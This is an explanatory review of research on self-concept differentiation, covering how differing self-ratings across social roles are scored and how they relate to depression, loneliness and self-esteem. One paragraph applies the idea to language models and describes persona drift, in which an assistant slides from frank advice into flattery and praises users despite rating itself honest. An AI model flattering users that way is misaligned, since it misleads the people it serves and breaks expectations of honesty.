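# Self-concept differentiation: seeing oneself differently in different roles, and its link to psychological adjustment

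## One person, several roles: the question and two opposed answers

Self-concept differentiation is how much a person's descriptions of their own personality differ across social roles. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s. In the usual study, students rate themselves on the same list of adjectives once for each of their roles and answer questionnaires about how they are feeling. Most of these studies have found that students whose self-ratings vary more across roles report poorer well-being. Researchers still disagree about what that result means, and some doubt that it holds when the ratings are scored in a better way.

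Suppose a woman called Ruth fills in such a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, she rates herself 6 for "talkative" among friends and 2 at work. The gap could be a strength, if her job calls for someone who listens and she is good at it. It could be a symptom, if she has no settled idea of what she is like and takes on the manner of whoever is in the room. Or it may have no bearing on how she is doing, since most people talk more over dinner than in a meeting.

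### The basic terms

A role is a social position with its own expectations. Five roles recur in this literature: student, employee, son or daughter, friend and romantic partner. In *Trait Self and True Self*, Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) asked 193 undergraduates at the University of Rochester about all five, which they took from a 1993 study by Donahue and colleagues.

A trait is a lasting disposition to feel and behave in a certain way. Personality psychologists commonly sort traits into five broad dimensions, the Big Five, which are illustrated here with adjectives that Sheldon and colleagues used. Extraversion is the tendency to be outgoing and energetic ("talkative", "active") rather than "shy" or "timid". People high in Neuroticism are prone to distress and would describe themselves as "insecure" or "unhappy" rather than "self-confident". Agreeableness describes how a person treats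 others, ranging from "kind" and "considerate" to "selfish" and "impolite". Conscientious people are "responsible" and "orderly" rather than "careless" and "scatterbrained". Openness to Experience includes curiosity and imagination, and its markers include "artistic" and "adventurous".

Ruth's trait profile is the set of ratings she gives herself on such a list. She has one profile as a friend and another as an employee, and researchers often ask for one more that describes her in general. Trait theorists have mostly cared about the general profile. McCrae and Costa, two leading trait theorists, even suggested that traits may be "our very selves". On that view, a personality test should place Ruth on each dimension as reliably as possible. Sheldon and colleagues complain that this makes it easy to overlook the difference between her 6 and her 2, or to treat it as measurement error.

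In these studies, adjustment means well-being, which covers self-esteem, mood, life satisfaction and the absence of depression, anxiety and stress. Participants nearly always report it themselves on standard questionnaires.

Researchers measure the link between self-concept differentiation and adjustment with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two measures have no straight-line relation. When *r* is positive, people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and when it is negative, they tend to score low on the other. Suppose the correlation between self-concept differentiation and depression is .35. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 61 in every 100 people in the half with more varied self-ratings would also be in the more depressed half of the sample, compared with 50 if the measures were unrelated. The other 39 would be in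 the less depressed half. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here about 12 per cent. That is a respectable link by the standards of personality research, but a poor basis for telling Ruth anything about herself. The correlation also doesn't show what causes the link. Varied self-ratings might wear people down, depression might unsettle how people see themselves, or some other trait might produce both.

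### The fragmentation view

Both readings of Ruth's answers go back to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James proposed that a man has as many social selves as there are groups of people whose opinion he cares about. A youth who is demure in front of his parents, for example, swears and swaggers among his friends. James wrote that this division may be "a discordant splitting" or "a perfectly harmonious division of labor". He illustrated the first with someone afraid to let one set of acquaintances know how he behaves with another, and the second with a man who is tender to his children and stern to the soldiers under his command.

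The frightened man differs from the officer in that he is hiding something, not in how much he changes between roles. The officer may well change more between home and barracks than the frightened man does between his two circles. Most of the later research still measured the size of the change, because that is easy to do with a questionnaire.

James returned to the divided self in 1902 and took a darker view of it. In the lecture *The Divided Self, and the Process of Its Unification*, he said that the normal growth of character consists chiefly in straightening out and unifying the inner self, and that the period of struggle tends to be unhappy. One of his cases involves a difference between roles. Annie Besant, a celebrated public speaker, wrote in her autobiography that she was combative on the platform but a coward in private, and that in a hotel she would go without what she wanted rather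 than ring for the waiter. James considered this an innocent inconsistency, though Besant said she had suffered greatly for it. His more serious cases are of a different kind. Saint Augustine, alone in a garden, was torn between his old will and his new one in a single moment, with no change of role. Later psychologists who cite James on the divided self are therefore applying an account of inner conflict to differences between settings, which needs an argument.

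Sheldon and colleagues also credit James with the phrase that best sums up this side of the debate, "torn-to-pieces hood", his translation of the German *Zerrissenheit*. They cite a 1955 book by Lindbergh for the phrase rather than any of James's own works.

The psychologist Prescott Lecky made the idea into a theory. Du and Kato (2019), in *A review on the relationship between self-multiplicity and psychological adjustment*, regard his *Self-Consistency* (1945) as the first work to directly address how having many selves relates to mental health. Lecky held that people have a basic motive to keep their view of themselves unified and consistent, and that the discord that results when they fail is a root of emotional disorder. Some clinicians were treating patients with hysteria and split personality, which gave them reason to find this plausible, and several proposed versions of it. Carl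 Rogers thought that people who can organize their various perceptions of themselves into one conscious self-concept feel freer and less tense. In Karen Horney's account, people who put on false masks have to hold back what they want to express in order to keep them on, which stunts their "true self" and leads to neurosis. Erik Erikson thought that someone who never forms a coherent identity is left with a confused one.

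Together, these form the fragmentation view, the claim that high differentiation is a sign of a divided self and poor adjustment. Jack Block, who published the first well-known test of this view in 1961, pictured a highly differentiated person as "an interpersonal chameleon, with no inner core of identity". Donahue and colleagues adopted his interpretation when they named self-concept differentiation in 1993.

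### The specialization view

Personality and social psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s saw the same variety as a sign of competence. Timothy Leary argued that people with a wide repertoire of ways to deal with others can meet the demands of different situations, and so should be less anxious and think better of themselves. Kenneth Gergen made a similar case in a 1972 magazine article, "The healthy, happy human being wears many masks". He argued that insisting on the same conduct everywhere makes the personality rigid and leaves people without the means to respond when circumstances change.

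According to the specialization view, high differentiation is a useful adaptation because roles differ in what they require. For example, few people would consider someone well integrated if she behaved the same way on a date as she does when running a project. Sheldon and colleagues do not take this side, but they write that it is reasonable to suppose that the roles of employee and student require more conscientiousness than those of friend or romantic partner.

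If less variation always goes with better adjustment, the fragmentation view seems to imply that the happiest person is exactly the same as a daughter, an employee and a lover, and that people should try to remove every difference. Sheldon and colleagues find this hard to accept, since perfect sameness could equally be a sign of rigidity. Pilarska (2017), in *Effects of self-concept differentiation on sense of identity*, adds a clinical objection, which is that psychiatrists treat rigid functioning as an essential criterion for diagnosing a personality disorder. She also notes that in 1952 Block expected a curve, with maladjustment at both extremes of consistency, although evidence did not support him.

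The rigidity objection is a good argument against advising people to be the same everywhere, but a weaker one against the fragmentation view as a claim about ordinary people. Hardly anyone gives identical ratings in all five roles, so even if complete consistency were harmful, it would not change the general trend.

### What the two sides disagree about

The fragmentation view predicts that differentiation will correlate negatively with self-esteem and positively with depression, while the specialization view predicts the reverse. If both are wrong, or if each is right about some people, the overall correlation could be near zero.

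The two camps may partly be arguing about different things. Du and Kato distinguish how different the role-selves are from how well they connect, which they call organization. Social psychologists praise difference because it gives flexibility, while clinicians worry about selves that do not connect. Lutz and Ross (2003), in *Elaboration versus Fragmentation*, make much the same distinction, between flexibility and integration, and observe that a person could in principle have either one alone or both.

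A study of adolescents by Harter and Monsour (1992), which Du and Kato describe, found that difference and conflict between self-portraits do not always increase together. The researchers asked pupils to describe in adjectives what they were like with their parents, with friends and in other company. The older the pupils, the less the adjectives for one setting overlapped with those for another. Conflict rose between the seventh grade and the ninth but fell again by the eleventh, whereas it should have risen steadily if difference by itself caused distress. Harter and Monsour attribute the fall to a growing capacity for abstract thought. In their account, ninth-graders can see that their self-portraits clash but cannot yet reconcile them, while many older pupils can. For example, a teenager who is cheerful with friends and gloomy with parents may decide that she is moody, and the contradiction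 stops bothering her. This explanation is an interpretation, and other things change between fourteen and seventeen, but the age pattern is hard to explain if difference and conflict are the same thing.

Paulhus and Martin (1988), also in Du and Kato's review, distinguished people who can adjust their behaviour to many kinds of demand from people who feel that the situation dictates what they do. Both groups vary their behaviour, but self-esteem was higher among people with more of this ability to adjust and lower among those who felt more controlled by the situation. Paulhus and Martin concluded that variability alone is not enough to judge whether someone is well adjusted. Ruth's 2 for "talkative" at work could mean that she is choosing to listen or that she feels she is not allowed to speak.

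### Behaving differently and describing oneself differently

Self-concept differentiation concerns how Ruth describes herself in each role, which may differ from how she behaves. She may describe herself as quieter at work without actually being quieter. A colleague could check her behavior by counting her words in meetings.

Du and Kato explain why one would expect variation in self-perception to go with variation in behaviour. People watch themselves act and hear how others respond, and so form a picture of what they are like in a given setting. When the setting recurs, they remember this picture, and it shapes what they do next. This explanation is plausible but is not a measurement of the correlation, and Pilarska cautions that it is unclear how closely the two kinds of variation are related.

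Researchers on both sides have nonetheless drawn on studies of both behaviour and self-description. Sandra Bem found in 1975 that people who combined traditionally masculine and feminine traits showed independence when others pressured them and playfulness when she gave them a kitten, which she took as evidence that a flexible repertoire is healthy. Côté, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2012) also measured variation in behaviour, but found that people whose manner towards others changed most had poorer relationships and a larger share of distant ones. So the two views do not differ simply because one relies on behaviour and the other on self-description. The distinction does limit what any one study can show. If students with varied self-ratings turn out to be more depressed, that is not evidence that acting differently at work and at home is harmful.

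Some questionnaires ask people directly whether they are much the same whoever they are with. The answers record how changeable people feel, and a person could feel very changeable while rating themselves fairly similarly in every role. Du and Kato suspect that some of the contradictions in the literature come from comparing results across such different measures.

### The same question about language models

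A similar question arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training gives a model a default persona, the character it presents to users, such as a patient and honest assistant. A company or a user can also tell the model to play a different persona, such as a strict examiner. Researchers can give the model the same list of adjectives in each setting and compare its answers, much as they would compare Ruth's. This matters to developers because of persona drift, in which a model departs from its intended persona during use without being asked to, as when an assistant slides from frank advice into flattery over a long conversation. On the fragmentation view, a model with widely varying self-descriptions would have no firm character and would drift easily. On the specialization view, the variation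 shows only that the model is fitting its answers to the setting, as instructed. The human studies can't settle which view is right for models, because they measure adjustment rather than whether a model keeps to its persona. As with people, a model's self-description may also differ from its behavior, since a model that rates itself "honest" on a questionnaire may still flatter the next user who pushes for praise.

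## How self-concept differentiation is measured

In *The Divided Self*, Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993) measured self-concept differentiation with a questionnaire on which people rated themselves in different roles, and calculated how closely each person's ratings agreed across roles. Later researchers have mostly kept the questionnaire but argued about the calculation.

### The rating procedure

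The original list had 60 trait adjectives. Participants first rated how well each one described them in general, then rated all 60 again for each of the five usual roles, from student to romantic partner. Each person made 360 ratings, but only the 300 role ratings go into the self-concept differentiation score. Researchers use the general ratings for other purposes, such as finding which role is most like the person's usual self.

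When Sheldon and colleagues followed this procedure, they gave participants a definition and a separate page for each role. The adjectives came in a different order on each page, which makes it harder to copy answers from one page to the next. The order of the roles also differed between participants, following a Latin square, in which each role appears equally often in each of the five positions. If everyone rated the romantic partner role last, a difference between that role and the others could be due to tiredness.

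A questionnaire this repetitive can tire participants. Sheldon and colleagues cut the list to 45 adjectives to spare theirs, then dropped five more, including "intelligent" and "tactful", because they did not clearly represent the intended Big Five trait. Baird (2003), in *Individual Differences in Within-Person Variability of Personality*, a master's thesis that examines the method closely, used only 20 adjectives and added a sixth role, "stranger", for times when people are only among strangers. The Polish questionnaire that Pilarska used has only seven adjectives: active, open-minded, loyal, self-confident, resourceful, independent and direct. All seven are positive, which affects the scores.

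### Two scores that use correlations

The correlations in the previous section were calculated across people, but these are calculated across adjectives, using two sets of ratings from the same person. Suppose Ruth rates herself on 60 adjectives as a friend and then on the same 60 as a worker. If the adjectives she rates high as a friend are also the ones she rates high as a worker, the correlation between the two roles is close to 1.

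Five roles make ten pairs, so Ruth has ten correlations. Sheldon and colleagues take their average and subtract it from 1:

*differentiation = 1 − mean correlation between roles*

Ruth scores 0 if all her profiles rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 if the correlations between them average zero.

Donahue and colleagues used a different calculation, which Jack Block had introduced in his 1961 study. It involves a principal component. Imagine having to replace Ruth's five columns with a single column of 60 numbers, and then reconstruct all five from it as accurately as possible, stretching or shrinking it to fit each role. The first principal component is the column that does this with the least error. If Ruth describes much the same woman in every role, this one column will account for nearly all the variation in her ratings. If she describes five unrelated women, it will account for little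 more than a fifth. The score is whatever remains:

*differentiation = 100 − percentage of variance that the first principal component explains*

This may look like a different kind of measure, but it uses the same information. Before looking for the component, the calculation gives all five columns the same average and the same spread, so that only the ten correlations affect the result. If every pair of roles happens to have the same correlation, *r*, the component's share of the variance follows directly from *r* and the number of roles, *k*:

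*share explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

With five roles and a correlation of .60 between each pair, the component explains (1 + 4 × .60) / 5, or 68 per cent, of the variance. Ruth would score 32 on Donahue's index and .40 on Sheldon's. With five roles, this formula always makes Donahue's score 80 times Sheldon's. In practice the correlations differ from pair to pair, so the component explains a little more than the formula predicts.

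The difference is usually small. Pilarska and Suchańska (2014), in *Self-Complexity and Self-Concept Differentiation*, scored about 870 Polish students and young graduates by several methods. The mean correlation between roles was .42, from which the formula predicts an average of about 46 on Donahue's index. The actual average was 45.77. Across participants, the mean correlation and Donahue's index correlated at −.95. This correlation is negative only because Pilarska and Suchańska did not subtract the mean correlation from 1. Sheldon and colleagues said they chose the simpler calculation for convenience, and the choice seems to have made little difference.

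The multiplier of 80 applies only to five roles. It is about 67 for three roles and about 83 for six. These are also the highest possible scores on Donahue's index, because a single component always explains at least one role's worth of variance. A score of 30 therefore means something slightly different in studies with different numbers of roles.

Neither score reflects the overall level of the ratings. If Ruth rated herself exactly one point lower on every adjective at work than among friends, her ratings for the two roles would still correlate perfectly. Her score goes up only when her ratings of some adjectives change relative to others. Donahue and colleagues accordingly described their index as a measure of how much a person's ordering of the adjectives, from most to least descriptive, changes between roles.

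### The cross-role standard deviation

A more direct approach is to calculate how much the ratings for each adjective vary across roles. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Suppose someone's ratings for "talkative" in three roles are 5, 4 and 4. The average is 4.33. The squared distances from it are .44, .11 and .11, which add up to .67 before rounding. Dividing by one less than the number of roles gives .33, and the square root of that is .58. Repeating this for every adjective and averaging the results gives the cross-role standard deviation.

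On this measure, the one-point drop in all of Ruth's ratings at work would count as a change. The spread is also calculated separately for each adjective, so her ratings on "organized" don't affect her spread on "talkative."

Donahue and colleagues also calculated this score, but left it out of their main results because it agreed so closely with the one from principal components. The two scores correlated at .79 in each of Baird's two samples, but at only .27 in the data that Pilarska and Suchańska analysed.

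The choice of adjectives may explain part of the gap. People who think well of themselves will rate themselves fairly high on all seven compliments on the Polish list. Their ratings then differ little from one adjective to the next, so changing one rating by a single point can greatly shift the correlation between two roles. Baird's list included "rude", "irritable" and "insecure" as well as more flattering words, so the ratings probably covered more of the scale. But the two studies also differed in country and number of roles, and neither varied the adjectives.

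The cross-role standard deviation depends partly on a person's average rating. On a scale from 0 to 4, someone can average 4 for "trustful" only by answering 4 in every role. People whose averages are near either end of the scale will therefore look consistent, while those in the middle have room to vary. Baird developed a corrected standard deviation that in effect compares people only with others who have the same average rating. With this correction, the link with well-being disappeared in both samples.

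### Two invented respondents

Baird made up two people to show how much the scores can disagree. Both rate themselves on eight adjectives in three roles. The last column gives the standard deviation of each adjective's ratings across the roles, which is the same for both people.

| Adjective | Person 1, Role 1 | Person 1, Role 2 | Person 1, Role 3 | Person 2, Role 1 | Person 2, Role 2 | Person 2, Role 3 | Spread across roles |
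|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | .58 |
| Nervous | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | .58 |
| Assertive | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | .58 |
| Organized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | .00 |
| Insightful | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | .58 |
| Hardworking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | .58 |
| Caring | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | .58 |
| Irritable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | .58 |
| Spread across adjectives | 1.81 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.71 | |

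Person 2's ratings are one point closer to the middle of the scale than Person 1's in all three roles, so both people's ratings change in the same way from role to role. Both rate themselves as more talkative in Role 1 and more nervous in Role 3, and neither person's rating of any trait changes by more than a point. Averaging the last column gives each of them a cross-role standard deviation of .51.

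The scores that use correlations are very different:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-role standard deviation | .51 | .51 |
| Variance the first component explains | 93.84% | 69.80% |
| Donahue's index | about 6 | about 30 |
| Mean correlation between roles | .91 | .54 |
| Sheldon's index | .09 | .46 |

Baird reports the percentages, and the correlations can be calculated from the ratings. Person 1's three roles correlate at .90, .89 and .93, and Person 2's at .55, .42 and .65. Putting each person's unrounded average correlation into the formula for three roles gives 93.8 per cent for Person 1 and 69.6 per cent for Person 2, so the formula works well here too.

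The ratings for "talkative" and "nervous" show the reason for the difference most clearly. Person 1 rates herself 5 on "talkative" and 1 on "nervous" in Role 1, and 4 and 2 in Role 3. The gap narrows, but "talkative" is still clearly the better description. Person 2 starts at 4 and 2 in Role 1, and the same one-point changes bring him to 3 on both in Role 3. He no longer rates himself as more talkative than nervous, so his ordering of the two adjectives has changed, while Person 1's has stayed the same.

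The same thing happens across the whole list. Person 1's adjectives fall into two groups so far apart that one-point shifts barely change the pattern, while Person 2's groups are close enough for the same shifts to mix them up. A correlation depends on the size of the changes between roles relative to the differences between adjectives, and the bottom row of the first table shows that those differences are about twice as large for Person 1.

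Baird concludes that Person 1 scores lower because the contrasts between her traits are sharper, which is irrelevant to the theory, and not because she is more consistent across roles. Donahue and colleagues might reply that they meant to measure changes in ordering, and that Person 2's ordering does change more. This fairly defends the index as they described it. But the fragmentation view concerns people who become someone different when they change roles, and these two change equally.

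Person 1 may not even have sharper contrasts in her personality. She may just prefer the ends of a rating scale, while Person 2 prefers the middle. If so, that difference alone would make one of them look five times as differentiated as the other. Pilarska used the cross-role standard deviation in her 2017 study out of concern about this kind of confounding.

Someone who gives every adjective the same rating in every role has a cross-role standard deviation of 0, which counts as perfect consistency. But the other two indices can't be calculated for that person, because they depend on correlations, which are undefined when the ratings don't vary. Baird had to leave out two students for this reason.

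### Limits of asking people role by role

Better arithmetic can't fix problems with the answers themselves. First, researchers choose the roles. A student who has never had a job or a partner still has to fill in a page about each, and may rate what she imagines she would be like. The pages also separate roles that often overlap. When Ruth has dinner with her boyfriend, she is a romantic partner and probably also a friend.

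In Baird's second study, about a hundred participants carried palmtop computers for a week. An alarm sounded up to eight times a day, and each time they rated themselves on the 20 adjectives and reported which role or roles they were in, a method known as experience sampling. Most people reported at least five of the six roles during the week, but some were missing one or more, most often romantic partner. The questionnaire had them rate themselves in all six, including any they hadn't reported that week.

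A role can also be too broad. Ruth may be loud with her old school friends and reserved with newer ones, so she has no obvious answer when asked how talkative she is as a friend. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*, a study of Chinese Canadians, dealt with this by having participants write down the initials of two friends, one Chinese Canadian and one European Canadian, and rate themselves with each on 40 adjectives. This makes the question much easier to answer, but the score describes two relationships, and someone who rates themselves differently with two friends might still give similar ratings for friendship and work.

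Memory is the second difficulty. To rate herself as a daughter, Ruth has to think back over many occasions and sum them up in a number from 1 to 7. Baird suggests that she may remember the pleasant occasions best, be unsure which ones belong to which role, or fall back on what people expect of a daughter. In that last case, her ratings would differ between roles because the expectations differ, even if she was much the same in all of them. She probably remembers less about roles she seldom occupies, so the errors may not be equal across the five pages.

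If people remember themselves accurately, those whose questionnaire answers differ more between roles should also rate themselves more differently between roles over the course of a week. Baird found little sign of this. The score from principal components correlated −.04 with how much participants' momentary self-ratings differed between roles. The correlation for the cross-role standard deviation was .14, which could easily be chance in a sample of that size. The corrected standard deviation had the highest correlation, .24, which is still weak.

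The week of alarms is an imperfect standard for judging the questionnaire. Baird analysed data from people who had completed two such weeks eight months apart. How much their extraversion varied from moment to moment was fairly stable, with a correlation of .60 between the two weeks, but the correlation for how much it varied between roles was only .12. If one week's variation between roles barely predicts another's, a questionnaire can't be expected to predict either very well. Baird checked this only for extraversion, so other traits may be steadier.

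The third difficulty is that the questionnaire repeats the same questions for each role. When Ruth reaches "talkative" for the fifth time, she may think she is expected to give a different answer. In ordinary conversation people avoid repeating what they have already told someone, and Baird suspected that the same habit inflates differences between roles on a questionnaire. Consistent with this, people who rate themselves in several roles on one questionnaire report larger gaps between those ratings and their general ones than people who rate themselves in a single role. Changing the order of the roles doesn't remove this effect, since whichever role comes second still follows another.

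The repetition would not affect comparisons between people if it raised everyone's score by the same amount, but some people may be more inclined than others to spread out their answers, whatever the subject. In a doctoral dissertation, *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, Baird (2006) found that people whose self-ratings varied more across roles or over time also tended to give more varied judgments about things unrelated to their personality. Part of a high score may therefore reflect a general habit of varying one's answers. Researchers can try to measure that habit separately by seeing how much people's ratings of other things vary. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, for instance, participants repeatedly rated the visual features of sets of images as well as rating themselves.

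Another option is to ask about each role on a different day. *Uncovering Hidden Framings in Dark Triad Self-Ratings* repeated its questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy for different contexts. It presented the sets in random order and recommended separate occasions for future work. On separate days, Ruth would be less likely to remember her earlier answers and contrast the new ones with them. But if she rated herself as a friend on a good day and as a worker on a bad one, the difference in her mood would count as a difference between the roles.

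## Do people with more differentiated self-concepts fare worse?

In most samples, people with more differentiated self-concepts fare modestly worse. Block found this in 1961, and later psychologists have found it among students, middle-aged women and retirees. None of them has shown that seeing oneself differently across roles makes a person unhappy. In the study with the longest follow-up, researchers recorded poor adjustment three decades before they recorded varied self-descriptions.

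### The first studies

Block asked people to describe themselves in eight relationships and scored the descriptions with his principal-component method. He expected people with either very consistent or highly variable descriptions to be less well adjusted, but found this only for those with highly variable ones.

This makes it less likely that a moderate degree of differentiation is best, but doesn't quite rule it out, because questionnaires are a poor way to find people who are both rigid and unhappy. Someone who insists that he is the same with everybody may be just as unwilling to admit that he feels low, and the questionnaire would then record him as consistent and content.

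In 1993, Donahue and colleagues studied college students and middle-aged women. In both groups, people with high differentiation had poorer emotional adjustment, including more depression. They also tended to reject social norms and scored low on socialization, roughly how far a person has absorbed society's rules.

The finding about norms fits poorly with the specialization view, because highly differentiated people seem to resist others' expectations. If most differentiation came from doing what a role calls for, as when Ruth is quiet at work because her job needs a listener, highly differentiated people should be unusually good at meeting expectations. A rebel who clashes with her employer and her parents but gets on well with her friends might also rate herself differently across roles, though she wouldn't be the skilled adapter that Gergen had in mind.

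### Following women from 21 to 52

Researchers had first assessed the middle-aged women at 21, so Donahue and colleagues could look for early signs of later differentiation. Women who were poorly adjusted at 21, or inclined to reject social norms, had more differentiated self-concepts at 52. So did women who, at about 43, were dissatisfied with how they performed their roles or had often changed jobs or relationships.

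Because of the three-decade gap, the link can't come entirely from people's mood on the day. A woman who fills in all her questionnaires during a bad week may describe herself as both depressed and inconsistent, but a bad week at 52 can't change the answers she gave at 21.

The same gap makes these data weak evidence that differentiation causes distress, because distress was measured first. Stronger evidence would show that, among women who were equally depressed at 21, the more differentiated were more depressed at 52. Donahue and colleagues' findings could have arisen in other ways. Early unhappiness may have kept some women from forming a settled view of themselves. Some may already have been highly differentiated at 21, and either condition could have led to the other. Or a lasting disposition such as Neuroticism may have produced both the distress at 21 and the varied self-ratings at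 52.

The results for jobs and relationships suggest that circumstances matter too. A woman who has had four employers and two husbands has many experiences to combine when she rates herself as an employee or a partner, and how she sees herself in each role may have changed for reasons unrelated to her mental health. Changing jobs or partners is also stressful, so it could raise both differentiation and distress. Unhappy people may also be quicker to leave a job or a marriage, in which case poor adjustment would cause the role changes.

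Donahue and colleagues concluded that they had strong evidence that differentiation is "a sign of fragmentation of the self". The word "sign" is apt because it does not imply that differentiation causes the fragmentation. The long-term evidence comes from a single generation of women, who were 52 by 1993 and so were born no later than about 1941. What people expected of a wife or a female employee changed a great deal during their adult lives. Men, or women born later, might show a different pattern.

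### Loneliness and depression in students

Sheldon and colleagues found a similar link among students in 1997. Lutz and Ross later tested 260 undergraduates at a private university in the American Midwest, who were 19 on average and about three-quarters women. The students rated themselves on 40 adjectives in each of the five usual roles, and Lutz and Ross scored the ratings with Block's method. Students with more differentiated self-concepts tended to be more depressed (r = .26) and lonelier (r = .33), and to have lower self-esteem (r = −.34).

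Lutz and Ross expected the link with loneliness because people probably use the same concepts to understand others as to understand themselves. Someone with an unstable picture of herself may therefore have an equally unstable picture of her friends, which would make it harder to feel close to them. They suggest that a fragmented self leads first to loneliness, which then leads to depression and low self-esteem. In support, they report that after they accounted for loneliness, neither depression nor self-esteem significantly improved the prediction of differentiation.

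Lutz and Ross's published correlations suggest that loneliness could explain most of the link between differentiation and depression, but less of the link with self-esteem. Holding loneliness constant reduces the correlation with depression from .26 to about .09, and the correlation with self-esteem from −.34 to about −.19. When Lutz and Ross entered all their adjustment measures together, self-esteem remained a significant predictor of differentiation alongside loneliness. Some of the link with self-esteem therefore seems to be independent of loneliness.

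Even for depression, the correlations don't establish that loneliness is the step between differentiation and depression, because the students answered everything at about the same time. The correlations would look the same if loneliness came first. For example, a lonely student might have no close friend with whom she can be herself, and so describe her role as a friend as a kind of performance.

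### Adults of different ages

Diehl, Hastings and Stanton (2001) found much the same pattern in adults across the life span, with high differentiation accompanying lower self-esteem and more anxiety and depression. This suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to students, who are still working out who they are. Differentiation also followed a U-shaped curve with age. It was lower in middle-aged people than in young adults, lowest in late middle age and higher again in old age, according to the summary by Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) in *How Does Self-Concept Differentiation Work in Chinese Retirees*.

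If so, people see themselves more similarly across roles as they settle into those roles, and more differently again as they lose them. But the later rise in differentiation is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues studied 158 retired staff of Henan University, aged 55 to 92, and found no relationship between age and differentiation (r = .01). A sample with that age range should have shown a rise from late middle age onwards.

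Unsteady answers could also produce a rise in differentiation scores in old age. In *Temporal Stability and Authenticity of Self-Representations in Adulthood*, Diehl, Jacobs and Hastings (2006) had 188 adults describe themselves in the same roles twice, four weeks apart. The descriptions were fairly stable, especially on the traits most central to how people saw themselves, but older adults' descriptions changed more than those of younger and middle-aged adults. If older adults' answers vary from month to month, they may also vary within a single questionnaire. Their ratings for different roles would then agree less, which would raise their differentiation scores even if they saw themselves as much the same in every role. Other researchers have found greater steadiness with age. *The advantages of aging greater stability of self representation* (2026), for example, links steadier self-descriptions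 to well-being and treats them as a benefit of growing older.

Diehl and his colleague Hay then studied how differentiation might affect people from day to day. *Contextualized self-representations in adulthood* (2007) reports their diary study of adults of all ages. People's level of differentiation was related to which positive and negative qualities they saw in themselves each day. Those daily self-views were related to how much negative emotion people felt and how much it fluctuated. In 2010, Hay and Diehl reported that older adults with low differentiation coped particularly well with stressful events at home.

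A diary helps with one of the problems from the previous section, since people only have to remember the past day. The results could mean that a divided self-concept makes it easier for a bad day to bring out a bad opinion of oneself. But someone who already had a low opinion of herself would probably produce the same records, because she would mark more faults in her diary, feel worse, and perhaps give more varied ratings on the role questionnaire.

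### Dissociation

Clinicians who worry about divided selves have often had dissociation in mind, a disruption in the normal integration of memory, identity, perception and consciousness. It ranges from mild forms such as daydreaming to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person's self splits into several. If high differentiation is a mild condition of the same kind, people who score high on it should report more dissociative experiences.

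Lutz and Ross found that people with more differentiated self-concepts did fare worse, with a correlation of .29 between differentiation and dissociation. Part of this correlation may be a matter of definition, because psychiatrists count disrupted identity as part of dissociation.

In *Self-concept integration and differentiation in subclinical individuals with dissociation proneness*, Chiu, Chang and Hui (2017) divided 90 college students into groups with low, medium and high proneness to dissociation and compared their self-concepts. According to Boer's (2022) master's thesis, *Relating College Students' Dissociative Experiences to Their Self-concepts*, the students first named the roles and circumstances in which they saw themselves differently. They then sorted 40 cards, each with a good or bad quality, among those roles and circumstances. Students high in dissociation proneness had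 more differentiated self-concepts and chose more negative cards.

In Chiu and colleagues' task, unlike the role questionnaire, students chose their own roles and could score higher by naming more of them as well as by describing them differently. A high score might therefore reflect having many roles rather than seeing oneself differently in each. Because some cards are negative, the scores of students prone to dissociation might also mainly reflect a poor opinion of themselves.

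Boer looked for the same link among first-year students at the University of Groningen and didn't find it. The students completed the sentence "I am…" twenty times, and Boer counted how many kinds of answer they gave and how specific the answers were. Neither count correlated with dissociation by more than .06 in either direction. But these counts are weak evidence about self-concept differentiation, because a student who writes "I am a sister", "I am funny" and "I am a feminist" has given three kinds of answer without suggesting that she changes between home and university. Boer did find the link with negativity that Chiu and colleagues had found. Students who felt more detached from themselves or their surroundings rated their own "I am" statements less favourably, with a correlation of −.20.

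### Combining 54 samples

In the first meta-analysis of this research, *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment*, Bleidorn and Ködding (2013) statistically combined results from 54 samples from more than 50 years of work. Overall, people with more differentiated self-concepts were less well adjusted, as the fragmentation view predicts.

Combining studies mostly removes the effect of chance. Any one sample of 100 students may show a strong link or none by chance, but 54 samples are unlikely to show a link in the same direction just by luck. Averaging doesn't, however, correct faults that the studies share. If the usual scoring method inflates the link, as Baird's results suggest, the average will be inflated too. The average can also be too high if researchers who found no link were less likely to publish.

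Bleidorn and Ködding found that the link between self-concept differentiation and poor adjustment depended largely on culture. The link was stronger in samples from more individualistic cultures, where people tend to see themselves as separate individuals rather than as parts of a group.

This cultural pattern is a problem for the older, clinical version of the fragmentation view. If everyone needs a unified self, as Lecky thought, a varied self should hurt a student in Beijing as much as one in Chicago. The pattern makes more sense if inconsistency is painful mainly where people are expected to be consistent. An American who notices that she is bold with friends and meek with her father may wonder which is the real her, while someone who grew up believing that a daughter should be meek has less reason to wonder.

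However, the comparison is between whole samples, and samples from different cultures also differ in language, in the adjectives researchers chose and perhaps in how people use rating scales. A country's individualism score also doesn't measure differences within that country, so the comparison doesn't show that the more individualistic students in a Chinese university would suffer more from being differentiated than their classmates.

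Zhu and colleagues think the link is universal. In their study, Chinese retirees rated themselves on 40 adjectives as a parent, son or daughter, worker, friend and partner. Differentiation correlated −.38 with psychological well-being, .38 with anxiety and .30 with depression. These correlations are at least as large as those in Lutz and Ross's American sample, although China is usually considered much less individualistic than the United States.

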